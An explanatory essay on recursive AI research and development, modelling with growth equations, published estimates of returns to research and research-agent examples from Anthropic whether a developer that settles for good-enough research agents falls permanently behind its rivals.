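# Recursive AI research and the cost of settling for good-enough research agents

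## What does the argument claim?

Recursive AI research and development is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The leading AI companies already do this in part, though people still set much of the direction. The argument is that a developer who settles for good-enough AI research agents will fall behind its rivals and never catch up, because each improvement speeds up the next.

In a simple example, two companies start the year with equally good models. The first puts every new model to work on its own research as soon as it is ready. The second keeps using last year's model because it is cheap to run, the staff know its faults, and it works well enough. By December the first company has done somewhat more research, so its next model is somewhat better and speeds up research further. The second company has also improved, but with a slower tool. Whether the gap between them then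 grows, holds steady or closes depends on facts about AI research that the example doesn't include.

### Research agents and the loop

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. Research includes deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

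A research agent is an AI system that carries out such tasks itself. Anthropic describes an engineering case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a few lines of text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two to three days.

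In its more ambitious research example, the company gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share findings. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

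The work becomes recursive when developers use the improved system for further research. Many writers call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about how much of it has to happen without people. Favaro and Clark reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The broader definition is more useful for a question about competition, because a developer can gain an advantage from AI long before AI can replace its researchers.

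A developer may also have a capable research agent without using it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls R&D "automatable" once AI can autonomously make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, the paper notes, companies might keep employing humans because of regulation or slow adoption. Similarly, a developer who settles for a good-enough agent could use a better one but does not.

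### Settling for good enough

In economics and psychology, satisficing means choosing an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, developed the idea in 1955 and contrasted the verb "satisfice" with "optimize" in 1956. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, find two elements in Simon's account. The chooser has an aspiration level, which is the least they will accept, and examines options or gathers information until something reaches that level. A house buyer might set separate levels for price, floor size and location. The levels can also change during the search, so a buyer who finds nothing for weeks may accept a house with one room fewer.

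Satisficing is not necessarily a mistake. Artinger and colleagues find that it typically does worse than optimizing when the chooser knows all the options and the odds. But a simple satisficing rule can beat an elaborate calculation when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. AI research looks more like the second case, since a developer seldom knows beforehand what a new agent will add to its work or what it will break. The claim that settling loses the race therefore needs evidence, because it doesn't follow from the definition of satisficing.

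Simon was interested in companies as well as individuals, and his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), was about how companies make decisions. By extension, a satisficing developer is a company or state that accepts research agents worse than the best it could build or use.

A satisficing agent is an AI system whose own goal has a finite point of completion, after which it has no reason to do more. Its developer need not be satisficing too. A company bent on winning could hand its research to thousands of agents that each fix one bug and stop, while a company content with modest progress could be running an old model that pursues some quantity without limit. So even if a developer who settles loses ground, it doesn't follow that the AI systems doing the research must have goals that nothing finite can satisfy. That conclusion also requires that an agent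 whose goal has a stopping point does worse research, which the rivalry between developers gives no reason to believe.

### Delay, discount and cap

"Content with last year's model" could describe a company that is always a year late, or one that stopped upgrading and never started again. The cost is very different. Let *P*(*t*) stand for the productivity of the best research agent that a developer could use at time *t*. There are then three ways to settle:

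| Way of settling | What the developer does | Productivity of the agents it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Adopts each new agent late, by a fixed time *d* | *P*(*t* − *d*) |
| Discount | Uses agents that are a constant fraction less productive | *c* × *P*(*t*), with *c* between 0 and 1 |
| Cap | Freezes its research agents at one level | *P*\*, whatever else becomes available |

If the best agent's productivity doubles every year, a developer who adopts everything a year late always works with half of the best productivity, the same as with a 50% discount. If productivity starts doubling every six months, the one-year delay leaves the developer with a quarter of the best, while the 50% discount still leaves it with half. A developer who caps its agents loses nothing on the day of the freeze, but with yearly doublings it loses half of the available productivity after one year and seven eighths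 after three.

These calculations treat *P*(*t*) as set from outside, which roughly describes the situation of a developer that rents its agents from another company. If a developer builds its own agents, slower research now lowers *P* later, and the loss can compound.

### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument needs the following:

1. Better research agents speed up AI research.
2. The feedback from better AI to faster research is strong enough for a gap between developers to grow.
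3. No other input to research, such as chips, data or human judgment, caps the gain.
4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances fast enough to close the gap.
5. A large gap in AI technology becomes lasting power.
6. Settling for adequate research agents really does mean slower research.

The loop requires that better agents speed up research. Otherwise, a better model is just a better product. This premise is the least disputed of the six. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, gives the usual reasoning in *When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. He says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today, whereas a company with AI of that standard could run thousands or millions of copies.

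Premise 6 can fail while premise 1 holds, although it sounds like the same claim in reverse. Premise 6 depends on whether the agents a developer passes up would have sped up that developer's own work. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing far more code. A company whose reviewers already have more code than they can handle loses little by declining an agent that writes code faster.

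The argument applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose agents do 80% of the work ten times as fast as before and people do the other 20% at the old pace. The whole job then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Agents twice as fast again would raise that only to about 4.2, and infinitely fast ones to 5. In this example, a developer that settles for the tenfold agents instead of the twentyfold ones gets half the agent speed but loses only about a seventh of its research speed.

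Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. They test the strength of the feedback by asking whether a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, with no growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. If it does, the growth rate climbs by itself, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it does not, a developer who settles still gets less research done, but its shortfall need not compound. Their own rough calculation suggests that the feedback is below this threshold at present but strengthening. They also warn that it could fall back below the threshold after passing it, because its strength can change as research proceeds. This matters because the argument concludes that the effect is permanent, which requires the feedback to last.

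A shortage of some input other than research agents could weaken the argument. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and three uses of computing power: testing ideas, running the research agents and training the final models. Davidson told Transformer that limited compute was the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI training company Mechanize, thought that automating research would be useful but would not by itself bring enormous progress. If one of these inputs is the limit, whoever holds the most of it has the advantage, and an adequate agent may be enough to make full use of it.

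Copying also undermines the argument. If a follower can learn the leader's methods within a few months, from published papers, new hires or theft, the leader cannot stay much more than a few months ahead, however fast its research runs. Settling for good-enough agents might even be cheaper, because the leader pays for the failed experiments and the follower copies what worked.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at optimizing AI R&D benchmarks, from the broad ones that the rest of the economy pays for, and say the narrow ones could advance rapidly on their own. A developer could then have a wide and growing lead on research benchmarks and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In that case, a company that settled for good-enough research agents would lose sales and reputation, which it might later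 win back.

Some of the argument's claims can therefore fail while others hold. Settling for good-enough agents slows a developer down if better agents speed up research, including the kind that developer does. The gap between the developer and its rivals keeps widening only if the feedback is also strong, other inputs are plentiful and copying is slow. The developer loses permanently only if all these conditions hold and its rivals can also turn their technological lead into power.

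### Where the argument comes from

The oldest piece of the argument is from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, the machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Ord points out that this implies repetition, with one system creating a second and the second creating a third. Cunningham and colleagues reject the word "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find or the loop may run into a bottleneck. In the passage that both works quote, Good describes humans being left far behind and does not mention competitors.

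In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the United States should keep China from obtaining the millions of chips that the most powerful AI would require. If the controls worked, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Amodei wrote that it was unclear whether such a world would last, but that there was "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter ones. This argument is about countries, and about a lead that begins with chips. It extends to a company that has as many chips as its rival but prefers an older agent only if the agents matter as much as the hardware.

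Ord comes closest to discussing the two companies in a list of dangers near the beginning of the paper. Writing in August 2026, Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and "a rival that is a few months behind", which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Ord then turns to the mathematics of how a single system's growth might accelerate, so he assumes the widening gap rather than deriving it.

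People draw different conclusions from the widening gap. Transformer sees an incentive for companies to hurry, because they stand to gain "a decisive advantage by automating first". Anthropic reasons similarly that a pause is hard to arrange because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Ord counts the gap among the possible reasons against pursuing recursive self-improvement, which might warrant speed limits or enforced pauses.

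Amodei has since moved some way towards restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. A limit in American law would apply to Anthropic's domestic competitors as well as Anthropic, but not to Chinese developers. To address this, Amodei proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

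## How does a head start change when AI speeds up AI research?

A developer who settles for good-enough research agents will fall permanently behind only if a small gap grows into a large one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a school of thought that assumes it will. Its supporters expect automated research to bring "exponentially compounding progress", after which any gap between the leader and its rivals "could only grow".

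Steady exponential growth widens the absolute gap between a leader and a follower, but it doesn't change the ratio between them or the time by which the follower lags. Suppose two developers each double their level of technology every six months, and the leader is at level 2 when the follower is at level 1. A year later they are at levels 8 and 4. The difference has grown from 1 to 4, but the leader is still twice as advanced and still six months ahead.

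Two other measures are more informative about a race. The time lead is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability ratio is the leader's level divided by the follower's at the same moment. The ratio matters to someone choosing between two models today, while the time lead matters to a follower that wants to know when it will match the leader's current model. When growth speeds up or slows down, one measure can rise while the other falls.

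### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often model the feedback with a single equation, which is also the starting point of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's paper:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *A* is the level of AI technology, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is its speed of improvement. The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* measures the strength of the feedback. Each time the technology doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^*r*. If *r* is 2, a doubling makes improvement four times as fast. If *r* is 0.5, a doubling makes it only about 1.4 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate falls even though *A* rises by more each month. The value of *r* depends largely on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, but the calculation of a lead works for any value.

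Dividing both sides by *A*^*r* and integrating over time gives the level at time *t*. For a developer that starts at level 1, the solutions are:

| Feedback exponent | Level at time *t* | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 1 | (1 + (1 − *r*)*kt*)^(1/(1 − *r*)) | Slower than exponential |
| *r* = 1 | e^(*kt*) | Exponential |
| *r* above 1 | (1 − (*r* − 1)*kt*)^(−1/(*r* − 1)) | Faster than exponential, reaching infinity at *t* = 1/((*r* − 1)*k*) |

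Three example curves with round numbers show how the regimes differ. They are illustrations, not estimates of real progress, and *t* is in months.

- For *r* = 0.5, let the level be (1 + *t*/12)². It quadruples in the first year, but the next quadrupling takes two years.
- For *r* = 1, let the level double every six months.
- For *r* = 2, let the level be 24/(24 − *t*). The first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3. All the remaining doublings fit in before month 24, when the curve blows up, meaning that it reaches infinity.

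For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled roughly every nine months. Growth in staff and computing power contributed to this rate, so it isn't a measure of *r*.

### One late start

If two developers are on the same curve and the follower is three months behind, the time lead stays at three months for every value of *r*. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is *A*(*t*)/*A*(*t* − 3), the factor by which the leader has grown over the past three months. This ratio rises if percentage growth is speeding up and falls if it is slowing down.

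| Feedback exponent | Capability ratio with a three-month lag |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.78 at month 0, 1.31 at month 12, 1.11 at month 48 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.41 throughout |
| *r* = 2 | 1.13 at month 0, 1.5 at month 18, 2 at month 21, 4 at month 23 |

The three curves start at different speeds, so whether a row rises or falls matters more than by how much. With *r* = 0.5 the follower catches up in relative terms, although the absolute gap grows from 0.44 to 2.44 over the same 48 months. With *r* = 2 the follower is three months behind in month 23, just as it was in month 0, but by then three months is long enough for the leader's technology to quadruple.

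Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. If both instead follow the curve for *r* = 2, the larger economy is further along the curve, so it grows faster and ends up with almost all of the combined output. Forethought finds the argument fairly strong but doubts that it holds if the countries behind copy the leader.

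When AI progress accelerates, a modest lead in time can become a large lead in capability near the end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a takeoff as an index of capability that rises from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but the second half of the index takes only about three. At the start, a follower six months behind trails by about 0.06 on the index. A rival that followed the leader's path three months late would be only halfway up when the leader finished. Part of this acceleration comes from growing computing power, so feedback from better AI is not the only reason a lead can widen this way.

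Gan also distinguishes the time lead from the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still remain ahead. The two are equal when leader and follower progress along the same curve without copying. They differ in Gan's scenario, where a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower has relied on copying and has less left to copy as the gap narrows. If both countries pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the capability gap stays fixed but the catch-up time shrinks. A follower that secretly resumed work after a one-year pause would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after a two-year pause only 5.7. The same capability gap can therefore amount to different numbers of months, depending on how fast the follower could close it.

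The cases above involve a single late start. A developer that builds its own agents and adopts every one of them three months late is set back more, because each late agent also delays the next. If *r* = 1 and all the feedback runs through the agents, the leader doubles its technology every six months, while the late developer takes about 7.8 months. After two years the leader is about 1.9 times as advanced, and the ratio keeps growing. A repeated delay therefore acts much like a permanent loss of about a quarter of the agents' productivity.

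### Permanently weaker agents

The next case is a developer whose agents are always 80% as productive as they could be. If agents do all the research, and its speed is proportional to their productivity, then *k* falls by a fifth. For every *r*, the developer then takes 25% longer to reach a given level than an otherwise identical rival. By month 30, it has reached the level that the rival reached in month 24.

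What this does to the capability ratio depends on the feedback. The two developers below start level.

| Feedback exponent | Capability ratio when one developer's agents are 80% as productive |
|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.23 at month 12, 1.33 at month 24, 1.42 at month 48, settling near 1.56 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.32 at month 12, 1.74 at month 24, 3.03 at month 48, growing without limit |
| *r* = 2 | 1.2 at month 12, 1.6 at month 18, 5.6 at month 23, infinite at month 24 |

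In the weak-feedback case, the developer with weaker agents falls behind at first and then keeps pace in relative terms. Its delay keeps growing, because it is a quarter of a period that keeps getting longer, but each month of delay matters less as growth slows.

In the strong-feedback case, the leader's capability reaches infinity in month 24, when the follower is only at level 5. The follower's capability reaches infinity in month 30. It reaches level 4 just 4.5 months after the leader's does, and every other finite level less than 6 months after. So the ratio of their capabilities can grow without limit while the leader stays less than six months ahead. The follower would be permanently defeated only if the leader did something in those months that the follower could not undo.

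Biologists have used this same equation to describe competition between molecules that copy themselves. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (Karev and Koonin, 2013) describes the three outcomes, using names from earlier work. An exponent below 1 gives "survival of everybody", in which each type keeps a fixed share of the population in the long run, proportional to *k*^(1/(1 − *r*)). For an exponent of 0.5 and rates of 1 and 0.8, the ratio of the shares is 1/0.64, or 1.56, the same limit as in the table. An exponent of 1 gives survival of the fittest, in which the type with the highest growth rate takes over. An exponent above 1 gives "survival of the common", in which the type that starts out most numerous can win even if it copies itself more slowly.

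This last result counts against the argument that settling loses the race. If the developer with 80% agents starts 30% ahead of a rival that uses the best agents available, the rival overtakes it after about 11 months with *r* = 1 and after about 8 months with *r* = 0.5. With *r* = 2, the rival never overtakes it, because the satisficing developer's curve goes to infinity in month 23 and the rival's in month 24. Under strong feedback, a leader can settle for somewhat weaker agents and stay ahead if its head start is large enough, which in this example means more than 25%. The same weakness does far more harm to a developer that starts level or behind.

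### Frozen agents

A developer that stops upgrading its research agents altogether loses the feedback that runs through them. If that is all the feedback there is, its technology improves by the same amount every month, whatever the value of *r*.

With *r* = 1 and a doubling every six months, the leader reaches level 16 after two years. A developer that froze its agents at the start reaches 3.8, because it still progresses at the rate both developers had on the first day. At that rate, it reaches 16 almost eleven years after the start. With *r* = 0.5, the frozen developer falls behind more slowly, but the gap still grows without limit. The leader is at 9 and the frozen developer at 5 after two years, and the leader is at 25 and the frozen developer at 9 after four.

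Freezing therefore slows a developer down even when feedback is too weak to produce acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which technology approaches a ceiling and every improvement takes time to pass into the next system. In one scenario, feedback never becomes strong enough to amplify a small gain, but a developer with this weak feedback still gets halfway to the ceiling about 2.7 years sooner than a developer with none, and four-fifths of the way about 22 years sooner. The developer without feedback takes 24 years to get halfway. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so the direction of the result is more informative than the dates.

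The capability ratio over time in the four cases is as follows:

| Way of settling | *r* between 0 and 1 | *r* = 1 | *r* above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One late start | Shrinks towards 1 | Stays constant | Grows without limit |
| The same delay for every new agent | Fades towards 1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| Permanently weaker agents | Settles at a fixed level | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
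| Frozen agents | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A developer that is delayed once falls further and further behind only if *r* is above 1. One that always uses weaker agents does so if *r* is 1 or more, and one that freezes its agents does so at any *r* above 0. The table assumes that rivals cannot copy each other and that the leader never runs short of other resources.

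### The time it takes to go round the loop

An equation that gives an infinite level of technology in month 24 has stopped describing anything real. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. What replaces the last part of the curve matters in practice, because most of the follower's losses occur there.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* first shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. The equation with a constant *r* cannot show this, because every exponent above 1 makes the curve blow up. Ord's counterexample is d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, where the percentage growth rate is log *A* and so rises as the technology improves. To check for a blow-up, Ord adds up the time needed for each small step upwards, which is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. If the speed is *A*², the total time stays below a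 fixed limit however high the curve climbs, so the curve reaches infinity by a finite date. If the speed is *A* log *A*, the total time grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

Ord suggests that such growth might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the others' work spills over, in proportion to the logarithm of their number. If two developers follow this curve, the ratio between their capabilities still grows forever. A lead can therefore keep growing without a singularity, which in mathematics is the point where a curve goes to infinity. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that many people use the word more loosely, for the outcome of any rapid takeoff in AI.

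Ord's second result concerns the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain sped up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so the technology cannot reach infinity by any date, however large the gains.

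A blow-up requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough. If the first trip around the loop takes half a year and each later trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many trips fit into one year. If the trips instead take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no blow-up even though each trip is shorter than the last. When the trips do shorten quickly enough, the size of the gain from each one hardly matters. Ord shows that adding the same small amount every time would be enough for a blow-up.

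The example with *r* = 2 changes considerably if the developer can put a new agent to work only every three months and research in between runs at the speed set by the current agent. Each generation then adds *A*²/8 to the level.

| Month | Level with continuous feedback | Level with a three-month generation time | Ratio to a follower one generation behind, with the same generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
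| 12 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 24 | Infinite | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 30 | – | 19 | 2.1 |
| 36 | – | 575 | 9.0 |

In month 24, when the continuous curve goes to infinity, the leader is only about 1.5 times as advanced as a follower three months behind. The minimum generation time keeps progress finite and gives the follower about an extra year. The ratio still grows, because each generation brings a larger percentage gain than the one before.

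Ord considers it quite plausible that each trip round the loop would instead multiply the technology by a constant factor. Growth would then accelerate only while the trips were getting shorter. After that, it would be exponential and very fast, and would eventually flatten as the technology approached some ceiling. If the doubling time fell from six months to one month, a three-month lag would correspond to a ratio of 1.41 at the beginning and 8 once the doubling time stopped falling. The ratio would then stay at 8 until growth slowed near the ceiling. If each trip added only a constant amount, growth would become linear and the ratio would shrink.

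### How short the loop can get

Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that such loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and that their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Improving the main training of a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that training a new leading model took about three months at the time, getting improved chips into use took many months, and building new chip factories took years.

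Training does not have to keep taking three months. A developer whose algorithms become twice as efficient can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this trade-off to estimate how much retraining slows progress. Its central assumption is that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because the developer uses one of the doublings to shorten training runs.

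In the growth equation, five doublings correspond to *r* = 1.2 and six to about 1.17, so retraining barely changes the central case. It matters far more when feedback is very strong. In Forethought's most aggressive scenario, a single doubling of software doubles the pace, so *r* = 2, as in the examples above. Retraining raises the requirement to two doublings, which lowers *r* to 1.5 and, from the same starting speed, moves the blow-up from month 24 to month 48. The estimate assumes that developers can split training across enough chips to finish sooner. If they cannot, retraining slows the process much more.

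The effect is also larger if automation arrives before developers have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, AI takes over research suddenly while a training run still lasts 100 days. Simulated progress then takes about 16 months to reach infinity, compared with about 5 months if new algorithms took effect immediately.

Burtsev's model limits how fast a lead can grow when improvements take time to feed back into research. Its reproduction number, *R*, compares how much an improvement raises research productivity with how much harder research becomes as it advances. When *R* is above 1, a small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. Burtsev finds that more research throughput, for instance from more chips or staff, can speed up this amplification, but its rate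 cannot exceed ln *R*/*τ*, where *τ* is the length of the cycle.

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a gap on that scale corresponds to a capability ratio. With *R* = 2 and a six-month cycle, a small gap can at most double every six months. A leader that is 10% ahead could be 21% ahead after six months and 46% ahead after a year. Extra research effort would not make the lead grow faster than this. The leader would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

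Amplification can also be temporary. In a second scenario from Burtsev, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1, then drops back as further progress becomes harder. The developer keeps its gains and stays well ahead of where it would have been without feedback. But if a rival goes through the same burst three months later, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's rises only while growth is accelerating. It falls again once growth slows, because the rival gets its own burst and the leader by then improves less in three months.

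## Do diminishing returns to research stop a lead from growing?

Research usually gets harder as a field advances, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If the difficulty of AI research grows faster than AI's contribution to the research effort, percentage growth falls and a single head start matters less over time. If the difficulty grows more slowly, percentage growth rises and the head start matters more. Published estimates disagree about which case applies.

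Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example in which ideas get harder to find while the AI workforce grows. One AI system writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two systems need three months to write the six and four systems need four and a half months to write the 18, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the first because the number of papers needed grows faster than the workforce.

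### The Jones equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the usual equation for this in 1995, to describe technology in the economy as a whole:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

For AI research, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their basic productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and is lower when people working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. Doubling the speed of progress takes twice as many researchers if *λ* is 1, and four times as many if it is 0.5. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* at 0.4 and a constant number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency cuts its percentage growth rate by about a quarter.

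If *L* is constant and *β* is above 0, percentage growth keeps falling. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Jones argues that technology grew exponentially because better technology also allowed the population to grow exponentially.

AI can do the same for the population of researchers, and much faster. If agents do all the research, the effective number of researchers is the compute available to run them, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, *A*. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives:

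d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

With compute held constant, this is the growth equation again, with a feedback exponent *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates by itself if the return to research, *λ*/*β*, exceeds 1.

| *λ* | *β* | Return to research (*λ*/*β*) | Feedback exponent (*r*) | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.1 | Each takes about 7% less time than the last |
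| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.9 | Each takes about 7% more time than the last |

After efficiency has doubled ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, it doubles twice as fast as at the start in the first case and half as fast in the second. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. Progress slows in the second because additional agents repeat more of each other's work.

Duplicated effort also reduces how much weaker agents slow research. With *λ* at 0.5, agents that are 80% as productive slow research by 11% instead of 20%, because some of the lost work would have been redundant.

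The letter *r* causes some confusion in this literature because Forethought uses it for the return to research, *λ*/*β*, while Ord uses it for the exponent in the growth equation. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values differ everywhere else. In the first row of the table, Forethought's *r* would be 1.25 and Ord's would be 1.1.

### Estimates from past research

Estimating the return to research doesn't require knowing *λ* or *β* separately. In the Jones equation, percentage growth stays steady only if the gain from adding researchers exactly offsets the loss from ideas getting harder to find. This happens when *λ* times the growth rate of research effort equals *β* times the growth rate of efficiency. The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort when progress is steady. If a field's workforce doubles every two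 years and its efficiency doubles every year, the return is 2.

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues infer from it that steady progress in such industries requires ever more research effort, so *β* is above 0. But this does not show that *λ*/*β* is below 1. Davidson has estimated that the cost of computing historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Forethought warns that these figures may be somewhat too high. Even so, chip research can require increasing effort and still have a *λ*/*β* far above 1.

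The main source for software is *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), in which Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents their chess result alongside later estimates by Ho and Parker Whitfill. Forethought reports their other results and adds its own rough estimate for algorithms in general.

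| Field | Return to research | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming, a type of optimization | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition, later estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
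| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | – | Forethought |

The estimate for language models is the most relevant, and its whole range is above 1. The estimate for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7% a year, which may be a poor measure of growth in the number of people improving those algorithms.

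Measuring research effort by headcount can also make the return look too high. Epoch's image-recognition estimate counts only researchers, but the computing power available for experiments was growing too and may have produced some of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues include both inputs, weighting each by its share of spending, and assume that total research effort has roughly tripled each year. Since one prominent estimate is that algorithmic efficiency has also tripled each year, they set the return to research at about 1, which is the threshold.

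That result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown. The estimates they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year counting every kind of software improvement. If effort triples each year, these figures imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

The lower estimates come from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest models. In Tadepalli's account, they explained a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The remaining factor of about 2.6 would have helped at any scale. If most past progress depended on ever larger training runs, research at a fixed scale could run into diminishing returns much sooner than we would expect from the historical record. Another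 explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute. In that case, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have found other improvements.

### How far an acceleration could run

Forethought put the return for AI software at about 1 to 4, then lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for a fixed stock of hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, went through the adjustments one at a time:

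| Adjustment | Reason | Return after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | More efficient training also makes more capable models possible | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding add further gains | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer get new hardware scales with untried, easy improvements | 1.7 |
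| Subtract 0.5 | Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

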